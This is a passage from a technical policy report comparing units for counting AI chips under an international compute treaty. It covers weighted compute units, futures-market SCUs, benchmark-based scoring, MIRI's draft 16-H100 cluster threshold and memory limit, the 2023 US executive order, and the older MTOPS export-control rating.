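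Under a treaty cap, the Chinese government would want a low total. It could count every 910B as the slowest version, leave out data centers that are still being tested, or discount the Ascends' performance because of their software. While the parties were setting baselines for future growth, it might instead raise the total by including planned capacity. Other states would have the same incentives, but few have published a series of figures that others could compare with their declarations.

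That series could also cause trouble for an honest government. Suppose local officials exaggerated, and 20% of the 2,185 exaFLOP/s doesn't exist. An accurate declaration would be about 1,750 exaFLOP/s, and rivals might conclude that China was hiding the equivalent of 440,000 H100s. If the government wanted to understate its stock, it could go back to FP32 and truthfully declare about 300 exaFLOP/s, if the conversion factor of 7.3 still holds.

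## Weighted compute units from the trading and metering of AI chips

Companies that rent out AI chips also have to compare different chip models, and they have proposed many units for doing so. Some measure only arithmetic speed, while others combine several ratings into one number. In October 2026, Li and colleagues counted at least five different units called a "standard" or "standardized compute unit" (SCU).

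### Futures on rented chips

In May 2026, the US exchange operator CME Group and Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU rental prices, announced futures contracts on the price of renting AI chips. An AI company could use them to protect itself against rising rents. According to Li and colleagues, the contracts were to use a unit called the SCU, equal to one H100 running in FP16 for an hour, with preset coefficients for converting other chips. The SCU measures chip time, but the same coefficients could express a country's stock of chips as an equivalent number of H100s.

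The final contracts don't seem to need coefficients. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. A Financial Times column republished by Al Bayan (2026) explains that an hour on an H100 is no substitute for an hour on a B200. It compares this problem with attempts to trade internet bandwidth in 1999, which struggled because quality and reliability varied too much for traders to agree on a standard.

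CME had planned to start trading in October. Campbell, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that the US regulator would not approve the contracts in time, and United Daily News (2026), citing the Financial Times, put the earliest start in 2027. Futures based on the rental indexes of Compute Desk (2026) began trading on an EU-regulated venue in December. These futures also have a separate index for each chip model (H100, H200, B200 and B300). Traders evidently want to distinguish the H100 from the H200, which an FP16 coefficient would treat as identical.

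A treaty with a single cap has to add unlike chips together, whereas a market can keep them separate because each buyer wants a particular kind. The treaty could weight chips by rental price, which reflects everything buyers value in a chip. The Financial Times column gives rents of about $5.86 an hour for the B200 and $2.77 for the H100, so a B200 would count as 2.1 H100s, close to its dense FP16 ratio of 2.3. But the groups of equal rental cost that Yan and colleagues compared imply that one H20 is worth about 0.36 of an H800, more than twice its FP16 ratio of 0.15.

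Prices would make a poor treaty unit. H100 rents peaked at $8 an hour in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025, so a country declaring its H100s in dollars of rent would have reported a drop of three-quarters even if it still had every chip. The ratios between different chips' rents may be steadier, but they depend on which rents the parties use. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies on-demand rents at cloud companies other than the largest, while Compute Desk uses private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. The US regulator is also worried about manipulation, because a few suppliers dominate an opaque market. A government that owns many of the chips and can influence their rents would be even harder to police.

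### One degree of compute

The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in a simpler unit, which it calls "one degree of compute" (DCU). One DCU is 312 trillion FP16 operations per second sustained for an hour, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. The A100's dense FP16 rate is also 312 trillion operations per second, so an A100 at full speed supplies one DCU per hour, an H100 about 3.2 and an H20 about 0.47. China's official total of 2,185 exaFLOP/s would equal 7 million DCU per hour.

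These values preserve the FP16 ratios between chips, so the DCU has the same strengths and weaknesses as a sum of FP16 rates. It is not entirely clear whether DataCanvas uses them, because Li and colleagues describe the DCU in one place as theoretical peak multiplied by time, but say elsewhere that its conversion coefficients are calibrated on workloads. DataCanvas separately counts the tokens that customers' models produce. A treaty could also count tokens separately, since their number depends heavily on the model and is a poor measure of the size of the stock.

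### The D-PIN formula

Li and colleagues' own unit, the D-PIN SCU, combines five ratings. Their company, KunlunMeta, has a commercial interest in it. D-PIN is a network of small data centers that are located in city buildings and contain chips from several makers.

For a chip with FP16 rate F (dense, in trillions of operations per second), memory capacity M (in GB), memory bandwidth B and interconnect bandwidth I (both in GB/s), the value is

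0.35 × F/989 + 0.20 × M/80 + 0.25 × B/3,350 + 0.15 × I/900 + 0.05 × E.

E is the chip's FP16 rate per watt divided by the H100's. The other divisors are the H100's ratings and the weights add up to 1, so an H100 has a value of 1. The calculation for the H20 is as follows.

| Quantity | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16, trillion operations per second | 989 | 148 | 0.150 | 0.35 | 0.052 |
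| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 1.200 | 0.20 | 0.240 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 1.194 | 0.25 | 0.299 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.000 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| FP16 rate per watt | 1.41 | 0.37 | 0.262 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | | 1.00 | 0.754 |

An H20 therefore counts as 0.75 of an H100, five times the ratio of their FP16 rates. Only 7% of that value comes from arithmetic speed. The H20 also scores higher than Huawei's Ascend 910B, which gets 0.51 even though its FP16 rate is about 2.5 times the H20's.

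The energy term raises the total when a chip is split into smaller ones. If a designer cuts an H100 into four equal chips, each has a quarter of the speed, memory, links and power but the same efficiency. Each counts as 0.2875 of an H100, so the four together count as 1.15 H100s. Adding efficiencies has the same problem as adding performance densities. A treaty that borrowed the formula should drop the energy term and spread its weight over the other terms.

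D-PIN then adjusts each server's total. A server with eight fully connected chips keeps 95% of its chips' summed value, whereas chips loosely connected over a public network keep 50%. D-PIN also reduces the value when chips overheat, develop faults or are already busy.

The adjustment for links comes from a cluster version of the roofline model. Suppose that a chip has a peak rate P and can exchange data with the others at an effective speed β. If a job performs C operations for every byte the chips exchange, it can use at most

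min(1, C × β/P)

of the peak. Li and colleagues estimate that when eight H100s pass data around a ring, each has an effective 514 GB/s. A job then needs about 1,900 operations per exchanged byte to keep the chips busy, and one with 1,000 can use at most 52% of the peak. The loss depends on the job as much as on the cables, so a fixed percentage for each type of connection is only a rough guess.

These adjustments may help a company decide where to run a job, but they would be easy to abuse in a declaration. Eight H100s count as 7.6 units when fully connected and 4 when loosely connected, so a state could almost halve its declared total by disconnecting cables before an inspection and reconnecting them afterwards.

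### Does the reference chip matter?

If the parties have a table of values based on the H100, they can divide every value by 0.754 to make the H20 equal 1. An H100 is then worth 1.33, and the ratio between any two chips stays the same. Li and colleagues prove this for any change that multiplies all five divisors by the same factor. They conclude that the choice of which chip equals 1.00 gives no maker an advantage.

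But putting a different chip's ratings into the formula changes the results, because real chips don't differ by the same factor in every rating. The authors acknowledge that uneven changes have this effect. The table shows the formula's results with three different reference chips, expressed in H100s.

| Chip whose ratings are the divisors | One H20 in H100s | One Ascend 910B in H100s |
|---|---|---|
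| H100 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| B300 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| H20 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

With the H20 as the reference, an H20 loses more than half its value and falls behind the 910B. The H20's arithmetic rate is so low that dividing by it makes every other chip's arithmetic look large, which in effect raises the weight of arithmetic. Changing the reference from the H100 to the B300 has a much smaller effect, because the B300 is better than the H100 in all five ratings by broadly similar factors. That change would still lower the total of a state with a million H20s by about 54,000 H100s.

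The parties could avoid this in two ways. They could keep the original divisors permanently, even after the last H100 has stopped working. Or they could multiply the five ratios, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them. The divisors then cancel out of every comparison, and an H20 is worth 0.52 H100s whichever chip is the reference. Li and colleagues' rule for converting old records would be correct for this product, but it is correct for their weighted sum only when all the divisors change by the same factor.

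### Datasheet values and calibrated values

Li and colleagues argue that datasheets can't show how much computing power customers really get. They therefore publish a second, calibrated set of values, which they say come from benchmarks and actual workloads on their platform. The gap between the two sets is the percentage by which the datasheet value exceeds the calibrated one.

| Chip | Datasheet value | Calibrated value | Gap |
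|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
| AMD MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
| Muxi C500 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

Calibration lowers the values of the two American chips and raises those of the two Chinese ones. In a declaration, a million 910Bs would count as 510,000 H100s using datasheet values and 740,000 using calibrated values. Some specifications are missing for a fifth chip, the Hygon K100, so its datasheet value is a range from 0.32 to 0.47. Its calibrated value of 0.42 falls within that range.

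Uncertainty in the datasheet figures doesn't explain the gaps for the 910B and C500. Even the highest plausible FP16 rate for the 910B raises its datasheet value only to 0.52. Sources list the C500's memory bandwidth as either 1.2 or 1.8 TB/s, and the table already uses the higher figure.

Wrong weights can't explain the MI300X's figure of 0.89, because its five ratios to the H100 range from about 1.0 to 2.4 and any weighted average of them would fall within that range. Something must have kept the chip well below its ratings, and weaker software is a plausible reason.

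The 910B's calibrated value of 0.74 is harder to believe, because the chip has only 0.38 of the H100's arithmetic rate and 0.48 of its memory bandwidth. On a job limited by either, it could reach 0.74 only if the H100 ran much further below its ratings than the 910B did. That is possible if the benchmark used poor software for the H100, or if the job needed the 910B's relatively large memory. People outside the company would need the test records to tell whether either was the case.

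Li and colleagues haven't published those records, nor have they reported how many chips of each type they tested, which AI models they ran or in what batch sizes. They state that outsiders can't recompute the calibrated values from public specifications. Their production evidence comes from one site in Shanghai with ten servers, six of them containing Chinese chips. The list of servers includes no H100s or H200s, so the H200's value presumably comes from tests elsewhere. The company also has a reason to favor high values for the Chinese chips, because higher values let it bill for more computing power.

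The site's own accounts mix the two kinds of value, which distorts the total. AMD's MI308X is a version of the MI300X for the Chinese market, with the same memory and links but only 18% of the arithmetic speed. D-PIN had no benchmark results for the MI308X and used the datasheet value, so a server with eight of them counts as 8.50 units. A server with eight MI300Xs uses the calibrated value and counts as 6.76, so replacing it with the much slower MI308X server would raise the site's total.

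The paper also checks the site's billing by multiplying the site's 59.5 units by 720 hours and 78% utilization. The result is 33,437 unit-hours, close to the roughly 33,000 that the site billed. This check doesn't test the chip values, because the bills use the same values and almost any set would pass.

So the gaps are good evidence that a chip's rank can depend on whether one uses ratings or measurements, but weak evidence of a 910B's actual performance.

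### The case for several dimensions

A weighted unit gives chips like the H20 some credit for their memory and links, which an arithmetic total does not. It would also have made it harder for the designers who slowed the H800's links or cut the H20's arithmetic to get a low rating without making the chip worse overall, because every improvement adds to the total.

The same rated operation can mean different things on different chips. NVIDIA's chips mostly multiply matrices, whereas FuriosaAI's RNGD chip works with tensor contractions, a more general operation that lets it do more calculation with each piece of data it fetches. Both perform the same multiplications and additions, but they differ in how many they can perform before waiting for data. The company Taalas wires a particular AI model directly into the silicon, so the chip's operations are useless for training a different model.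 No list of ratings would help much with such a chip, and a treaty would need a separate category for it.

### The case against a weighted sum

A single weighted value is still wrong for most jobs. The D-PIN formula gives the H20 a value of 0.75, which overstates its performance fivefold on work limited by arithmetic and understates it by more than a third on work limited by memory bandwidth. That value is accurate only for one mix of the two kinds of work.

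The weights are also open to negotiation, and each side could find a respectable technical argument for the ones it preferred. The D-PIN formula counts the chips of the two invented countries from earlier as about 401,000 H100s for Country A and 717,000 for Country B, although the two countries are nearly equal in FP16. If the weight of arithmetic were 0.70 instead of 0.35, with the other weights reduced in proportion, B's lead would shrink from 79% to 37%.

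Li and colleagues took their initial weights from industry experience. They propose replacing them with weights that bring the formula's values as close as possible to each chip's measured speed relative to an H100, but they haven't yet done this with a full set of data. The fitted weights would also be open to dispute, because someone has to decide how much each benchmark task counts. And since faster chips usually have faster memory too, the data may fit almost equally well whether the formula gives more weight to arithmetic speed or to memory bandwidth.

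Weights can mislead even when everyone agrees on them. Another SCU, proposed by Kohlenberg in May 2026, gives a weight of 0.50 to the GPU's arithmetic, 0.10 to that of the ordinary processor, and 0.20 each to memory capacity and bandwidth. As Li and colleagues describe it, the formula adds up the raw numbers before dividing by the H100's total:

0.50 × 989 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.20 × 3,350 = 1,192.5.

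Bandwidth therefore contributes 56% of the H100's value and memory capacity just over 1%, although the formula weights them equally. An H20 with the same ordinary processor would be worth 0.76 H100s. If bandwidth were in terabytes per second instead of gigabytes per second, that H20 would be worth 0.20 H100s.

The deeper problem with adding ratings is that ample memory can make up for a lack of computing power in the total, but not in a training run. A device with the H20's memory and links but no ability to calculate would still count as 0.69 of an H100 in D-PIN's unit. By the ratings Golden and colleagues list, a Groq chip would count as at least 6 H100s and a Cerebras CS-3 as about 1,600, almost entirely because of their memory bandwidth. A state could therefore still use these chips to inflate its baseline.

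Under a cap, by contrast, a state that mainly wanted to train models could choose chips with fast arithmetic and modest memory. If a new version of the H100 had twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory, links and power, its D-PIN value would be only 40% higher. The state could therefore double its peak speed while using only 40% more of its allowance.

Multiplying the ratings instead of adding them would prevent the most extreme cases, since a chip with no arithmetic would count as zero. But a chip with no fast links would also count as zero, even if it served small models well, and the weights would still be negotiable. Publishing the separate totals avoids both problems and lets each side apply its own weights, though it doesn't produce a single number for a simple cap.

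### A unit based on benchmarks

The parties could run a fixed set of tasks on each chip and compare its speed with an H100's, instead of weighting its ratings. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, already fixes the models, data and required accuracy so that companies can compare different hardware. A treaty version might include training a model, processing a long prompt, generating text for many users and exchanging data between chips.

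The tasks would still need weights. In Yan and colleagues' results, the H20 is worth about 0.95 H800s for generating text and 0.11 for training. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.53 H800s if the H800 is the reference chip, but only 0.20 if the H20 is. A benchmark unit should instead use the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two task ratios, because it gives 0.32 with either reference.

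A chip's speed can vary even on a single task. SemiAnalysis continuously tests the H100 with three software packages and publishes curves showing how total output changes with the speed each user gets. Treaty negotiators would have to pick a point on the curve, and that choice alone could favor one country's chips.

The result also depends on who tunes the software. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* relies on tests and reference numbers from NVIDIA's benchmarking team, which used one training framework. NVIDIA's engineers know how to get the most out of its chips in that framework, but many customers use other frameworks. A company with fewer engineers might get lower results from equally good hardware.

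A state near its cap would want a low score, whereas cloud companies want high ones. It could lower its score by using poor software, reducing the chips' power limits, running small batches or letting the machines overheat. With software optimizations switched off, Golden and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 2.14 times. If the whole test slowed by that factor, a million H100s would count as about 467,000.

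D-PIN's spot checks wouldn't catch an operator who understates a server's speed. Each check sends the server a surprise calculation and requires the right answer before a deadline. Li and colleagues calculate how often to check in order to deter cheating. If p is the chance of a check, q the chance that it detects the false claim and Λ the penalty, then p × q × Λ has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. This works against operators who exaggerate, because a slow server misses the deadline. But an operator who understates a fast server's speed can delay its answer, so q is close to zero and more frequent checks don't help.

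Inspectors would do better to bring their own software, choose the chips at random and measure power and clock speed during the test. If a chip draws far less power than its rating on a demanding calculation, either the software is badly written or someone has deliberately slowed the chip. The parties could also score each chip model by the best result anyone has achieved with it, so that a state would gain nothing from a bad result of its own. This would work well for the H100, because many companies publish results for it, but for a chip that only one government owns, the parties would probably have to use the peak calculated from the chip's design.

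Using the best known result can also put a state over its cap without it buying any chips. Suppose a state is exactly at its cap with a million chips valued at 0.5 H100s each, and a rival publishes software that raises the best result to 0.6. The state is now 20% over its cap. The parties could freeze the values when they sign the treaty, but then the unit would gradually stop measuring what the chips can do, which was the reason for using benchmarks.

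## A draft superintelligence treaty with a 16-H100 threshold

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI is a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, or AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, without using benchmarks or weights, and sets no limit on a country's total. States would have to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and let inspectors monitor it. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are.

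### Where the 16 comes from

The limit on clusters supports limits on training. The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs of more than 10²². If N chips each have a rated speed R and use a share u of it, a run of C operations takes

t = C / (N × R × u).

In FP8 at 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore reach the lower threshold, but reaching the higher one would be impractical. Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that ordinary people wouldn't cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One reason they didn't set the limit lower is that clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may already be quite difficult to find.

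By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years and 64 H100s about 250 years. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, the limit would have to fall to about 5 H100s after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same models out of reach. The draft would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. How low the limit has to be depends on how well those restrictions work.

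### Two definitions joined by "or"

The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second "or" a TPP of 15,824. For the H100, these are the same, because TPP multiplies the 989 by the bit length, 16. The combined FP16 rate of 16 H100s is also 15,824 trillion operations per second, but only because the chip count happens to equal the bit length. A cluster needs registration if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

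The table shows how many chips of each type are needed to cross the threshold. The 8-bit column uses Epoch AI's definition of an H100-equivalent, and the figure for Rubin's memory is the widely reported 288 GB.

| Chip | By FP16 | By TPP | By 8-bit rate | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 51 | 51 | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| H20 | 107 | 107 | 107 | 14 |
| Ascend 910C | 22 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
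| B300 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Rubin | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The FP16 and TPP halves of the definition give the same result for the older chips but not for the B300 and Rubin, because TPP counts those chips' fast low-bit modes. Epoch AI's unit matches the FP16 half for the B300 and the TPP half for Rubin, so it isn't equivalent to either half.

It is unclear which half would apply. The definition of a cluster bases its "effective" capacity on "the sum of per-chip TPP", which supports the TPP reading, but it doesn't explain "effective". An operator could therefore argue for a discount because its software is poor or it has limited its chips' speed. The choice matters most for Rubin. Under the FP16 reading, a group of three chips could stay unregistered and would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁴ operations in FP8 at 50% utilization. Under the TPP reading, only a single chip could stay unregistered,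 and it would need 3.6 years to perform the same number of operations.

The draft already contains a good solution to this. It counts the operations in a training run as either the FP16 equivalent or the actual number, "whichever is higher". Using the same wording in the definition of an H100-equivalent would solve the problem for every chip in the table.

Rounding can also decide borderline cases. An earlier version of the text put the capacity of 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion operations per second instead of 15,824. A group of 107 H20s has 15,836, which is under the older figure but over the newer one. If each H100 is counted at the 989.5 implied by NVIDIA's table, 16 of them total 15,832 and also exceed the newer figure, although the treaty is supposed to allow exactly 16.

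### Why the draft also limits memory

Scher and colleagues chose H100-equivalents because they think speed of operations is a chip's most relevant property, and because the H100 is a familiar reference point. They accept that memory and other features affect training but consider them less important overall. The original draft limited only computing capacity.

MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a violator might train a model across many sites, each too small to require registration. The draft had already banned this, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. But inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

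A memory limit restricts what a small site can contribute, because each site normally has to hold all or a large part of the model, along with working data several times the size of the parameters. Under the original wording, a site could have had 106 unregistered H20s, with about 10,200 GB of memory, but now it can have only 13, with 1,248 GB. It takes 14 H20s or 10 H200s to cross the memory limit, so the two chips count much more alike than they would under an arithmetic limit.

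MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites. The simulation behind this estimate extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, so the figures may be quite wrong. The direction seems right, though, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends limiting both memory and computing power, alongside chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

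As a side effect, memory now decides when most of these chips need registration. For the A100, H20 and 910C, the memory limit is much stricter than the arithmetic limit (TPP), and for the B300 the two are equally strict. That is a little odd for a treaty whose drafters consider arithmetic more important, but the two limits also protect against different designs. A chipmaker could get around a memory limit on its own by building fast chips with little memory. In the extreme case of Groq's chip, it would take more than 5,500 chips to cross the threshold by memory but only 43 by TPP.

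The treaty would also have to define memory. The text refers to "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, a narrower category. NVIDIA's planned Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of cheaper memory, would count under the broad term but not the narrow one. The broad term could also cover people the drafters meant to leave alone. Apple has sold desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory shared between the graphics circuits and the rest of the processor, and three of the 512 GB machines in one office would exceed 1,280 GB.

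### Links decide what counts as one cluster

Adding up link speeds across a country doesn't show which chips can work together. The NVLink connections of 125 servers with eight H100s each total 900 TB/s whether the servers are in one hall or in 125 different towns, but the servers can easily train a large model together only if they are in the same hall.

Link speed matters because chips exchange gradients during training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit gradients is 140 GB. An H100 can send that over NVLink, at 450 GB/s in each direction, in about 0.3 seconds. The same transfer takes 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or about 3.1 GB/s, and 19 minutes over a fast home connection of 1 Gbit/s. In conventional training, the chips repeat this exchange after every batch of examples, so with slow links they would spend most of their time waiting.

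The draft uses link speed to decide which chips belong together, then adds up their arithmetic performance and memory. Chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same job. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links AI companies use for training but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

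That gap is becoming less useful. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that reduce communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. A thousandfold reduction would cut the 19 minutes to about a second. These methods can reduce efficiency or the quality of the model, so fast links still matter, but a slow connection no longer shows that two sites are working separately. The draft covers such sites because they work on the same job, which is much harder for an inspector to establish than the speed of a cable.

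The link test also has a drafting problem because it adds up the bandwidth between all the machines, so the total grows with the group. Under a literal reading, 48 strangers who each have an RTX 4090 and a 1 Gbit/s internet connection could count as one cluster, since their connections total 48 Gbit/s and their cards total just over 16 H100-equivalents in TPP. Measuring the bandwidth between each pair of machines would avoid this.

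"Physically co-located" is vague too. One of the draft's examples of a cluster is three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s. If three companies in an office tower had one such server each, the servers would together count as a cluster, even if none of the companies knew about the others. A treaty would have to specify who registers that cluster, or count only chips under common control. But the second option would encourage violators to split ownership on paper.

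### The 2023 US executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a similar definition, though only to decide which clusters companies had to report to the government. Its interim rule covered machines in a single data center, connected by networks faster than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

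The order didn't specify a number format for its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A company would have reached it with about 101,000 H100s in FP16, 51,000 in dense FP8 or 25,000 in sparse FP8. With the B300, which came out later, it would have needed about 44,000 chips in FP16 or 7,400 in dense FP4. A company with 20,000 B300s would therefore have been under the threshold in FP16 and over it in dense FP4, so it could have defended either reporting them or not.

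The order also covered a cluster only if it met all the conditions, so an operator could avoid reporting by dividing its chips between two data centers. The draft treaty's alternative conditions make this harder, because separating the chips physically doesn't help if they still work together. At FP16 rates, the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is also about 6,300 times the treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

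### Splitting clusters and finding the pieces

The draft explicitly bars states from breaking up, hiding or reassigning chips to escape the definition of a cluster, and from rotating unregistered chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Like the US rule on linked data centers, this ban depends partly on what the owner is doing with the chips. A university, for example, may have a good reason to move eight H100s to another campus.

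To enforce the ban, inspectors would first have to find the chips, and a group of 16 H100s draws only about 11 kilowatts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as the forbidden facilities get smaller, the search for hidden chips is the first verification method to fail, while monitoring registered sites and tracking new chips can still work at low limits. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by the paper's estimate, which is over 600 times the draft's limit.

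Even that figure depends on the type of chip, since the same power can run over five times as many H100-equivalents in B200s as in H20s. A state that wanted to hide as much computing capacity as possible from satellites would therefore choose its newest chips.

Scher and colleagues' timetable has inspectors monitoring clusters of over 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, over 1,000 by day 10 and over 100 by day 100, and allows two years to find the rest. The timetable seems more realistic than the deadline in the treaty text, which gives states only 120 days to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the timetable could be in violation for most of those two years.

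Challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, may not help much. The draft allows at most 20 a year in each country and requires every member of its Executive Council to consent to each one. The initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. For small clusters, sales records and whistleblowers would probably be more useful.

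### What goes into the register

For each cluster above the limit, a state would report the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects between them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips, so the register shouldn't become badly outdated between updates.

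Broken and surplus chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. This closes the scrapping loophole described earlier. It makes the total too high, but for a treaty meant to prevent secret training, overcounting is safer than undercounting. If a state has a million chips, a tenth of them break each year, and certification takes six months, about 50,000 registered chips will be broken at any time.

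Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. The exception, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focuses on tracking production. Besides inspections, Scher and Thiergart describe remote location checks that would rely on security features in the chips. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that such features would take two to five more years to develop, so they rely on inspectors at first.

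Filling the register would take a lot of work. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. (The 20.2 million may be a count of H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's total in that unit is about the same.) Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records could locate a much larger share.

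### Does an inventory make the unit unnecessary?

A complete register makes the choice of unit much less important, because anyone who can read it can recompute the national total in another unit. An inspector who sees 10,000 H100s at one site can work out that they could perform 10²⁴ FP8 operations in about 28 hours at 50% utilization. The list of interconnects also shows how many chips can work together, which no national total does.

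But the treaty needs a unit to determine which clusters go into the register. An error in that unit is less serious than it would be in a national cap, because it affects only clusters near the threshold. A state must register eight B300s whether they count as 18 or 27 H100-equivalents, since both figures are above 16.

The unit would matter more if the Executive Council used its power under the draft to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to stop any state from building up a stockpile and then leaving the treaty, but the draft gives no unit for it. If the limit were a million H100-equivalents, manufacturers could make about 440,000 B300s by the FP16 definition but only 293,000 by TPP. Separate quotas for each chip model would avoid the need for a common unit, and they might be practical because few companies make these chips. The parties would still have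 to negotiate how many B300s to allow for each Ascend 910C, which raises the same dispute about conversion.

States might also need a unit before they have a register. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to the treaty that would start with the United States and China exchanging confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. They don't say how to measure capacity. If the two governments exchanged totals without lists of chips, neither could convert the other's figures, so an agreed unit would matter most in these early exchanges.

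Other countries could be in the same position later. The draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body collects but doesn't promise other members the same access. A state that sees only the published totals depends entirely on the unit used to calculate them.

### Who would revise the conversion table?

The draft defines H100-equivalents by a formula rather than a conversion table, so any chip with undisputed ratings gets a value without a vote. This works for the H100 but would work less well for Huawei's 910B, whose published FP16 ratings differ by up to a third, or for a chip that only its owner can test. In practice, the parties would need a list of agreed ratings and someone to maintain it.

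Under the draft, the technical body could propose changes to technical definitions, and its director-general could change the cluster size limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The immediate change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus. Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. The emergency power explicitly covers cluster size but not the definition of an H100-equivalent, so it is unclear whether the director-general could use it to correct a chip's value. If not, lowering the limit for everyone would be easier than correcting the value of one chip.

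The United States and China could each veto any lasting change, and each would have reason to if a revision raised the value of its own chips near a limit, or lowered it just before the parties set allowances. The veto protects them from a biased technical body, but it also keeps an outdated value in force whenever one of them benefits from it.

Revisions might be rare, because the draft would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Once the chips already in development came out, there would be few new ones to rate. Keeping ratings current would be much harder under a treaty that let chip design continue. The draft schedules a review conference every three years, and if the dense FP16 speed of new chips kept doubling every 1.43 years, as it has recently, it would more than quadruple between conferences.

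A default rule for disputed chips would make a veto less damaging. Until the parties agreed on a rating, a chip could count at the highest value that any credible source or test supports. Its owner would then have a reason to provide evidence for a lower value rather than block the decision. When setting baselines for future growth, the parties would have to use the lowest such value instead.

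## How earlier regimes weighted unlike items: MTOPS, effective kilograms and ship tonnage

Governments agreed on ways to add up unlike items long before AI chips became a concern. From 1991 to 2006, the United States and its partners rated computers for export control in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Nuclear inspectors convert quantities of uranium and plutonium into effective kilograms. In the 1920s and 1930s, rival naval powers limited each other's ships by standard displacement, a measure of weight.

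### How MTOPS added up processors

The full name of the computer rating was composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the formula along with the reasons for dropping it. The calculation starts with a computing element, typically one arithmetic unit. If an element performs R million operations per second, its rating is

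R × (1/3 + bits/96),

where "bits" is the length of the numbers. A 64-bit operation counts as 1, a 16-bit one as 0.5 and an 8-bit one as 0.42. TPP discounts short numbers much more steeply, since it values an 8-bit operation at an eighth of a 64-bit one. By the old factors, a B300 would be worth 6.1 H100s, compared with 3.4 in TPP.

A computer's MTOPS rating was lower than the sum of its elements' ratings, presumably because large machines lose time to coordination. The fastest element counted in full. If the elements shared memory, each of the others counted at 75% of its own rating. If they didn't, the 2nd to 32nd counted at 75%, the 33rd to 64th at 60%, the 65th to 256th at 45% and the rest at 30%.

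This makes the rating a poor unit for a national total. A machine with 1,000 identical elements, separate memories and fast links rates 353 times as high as one element. Two machines with 500 elements each would rate 203 times as high as one element apiece, for a total of 406. A state declaring its stock in MTOPS could therefore have cut the total for those two machines by 13% by joining them.

Links slower than 20 megabytes per second generally lowered the rating further. Gigabit Ethernet, an ordinary office network, carries 125 megabytes per second, and the H100's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second. Once every serious link was faster than 20 megabytes per second, this part of the formula no longer distinguished good connections from mediocre ones.

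### A threshold that kept rising

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces changes in the rating above which US companies needed an export license. From 1996, the values below apply to exports to countries such as China and Russia.

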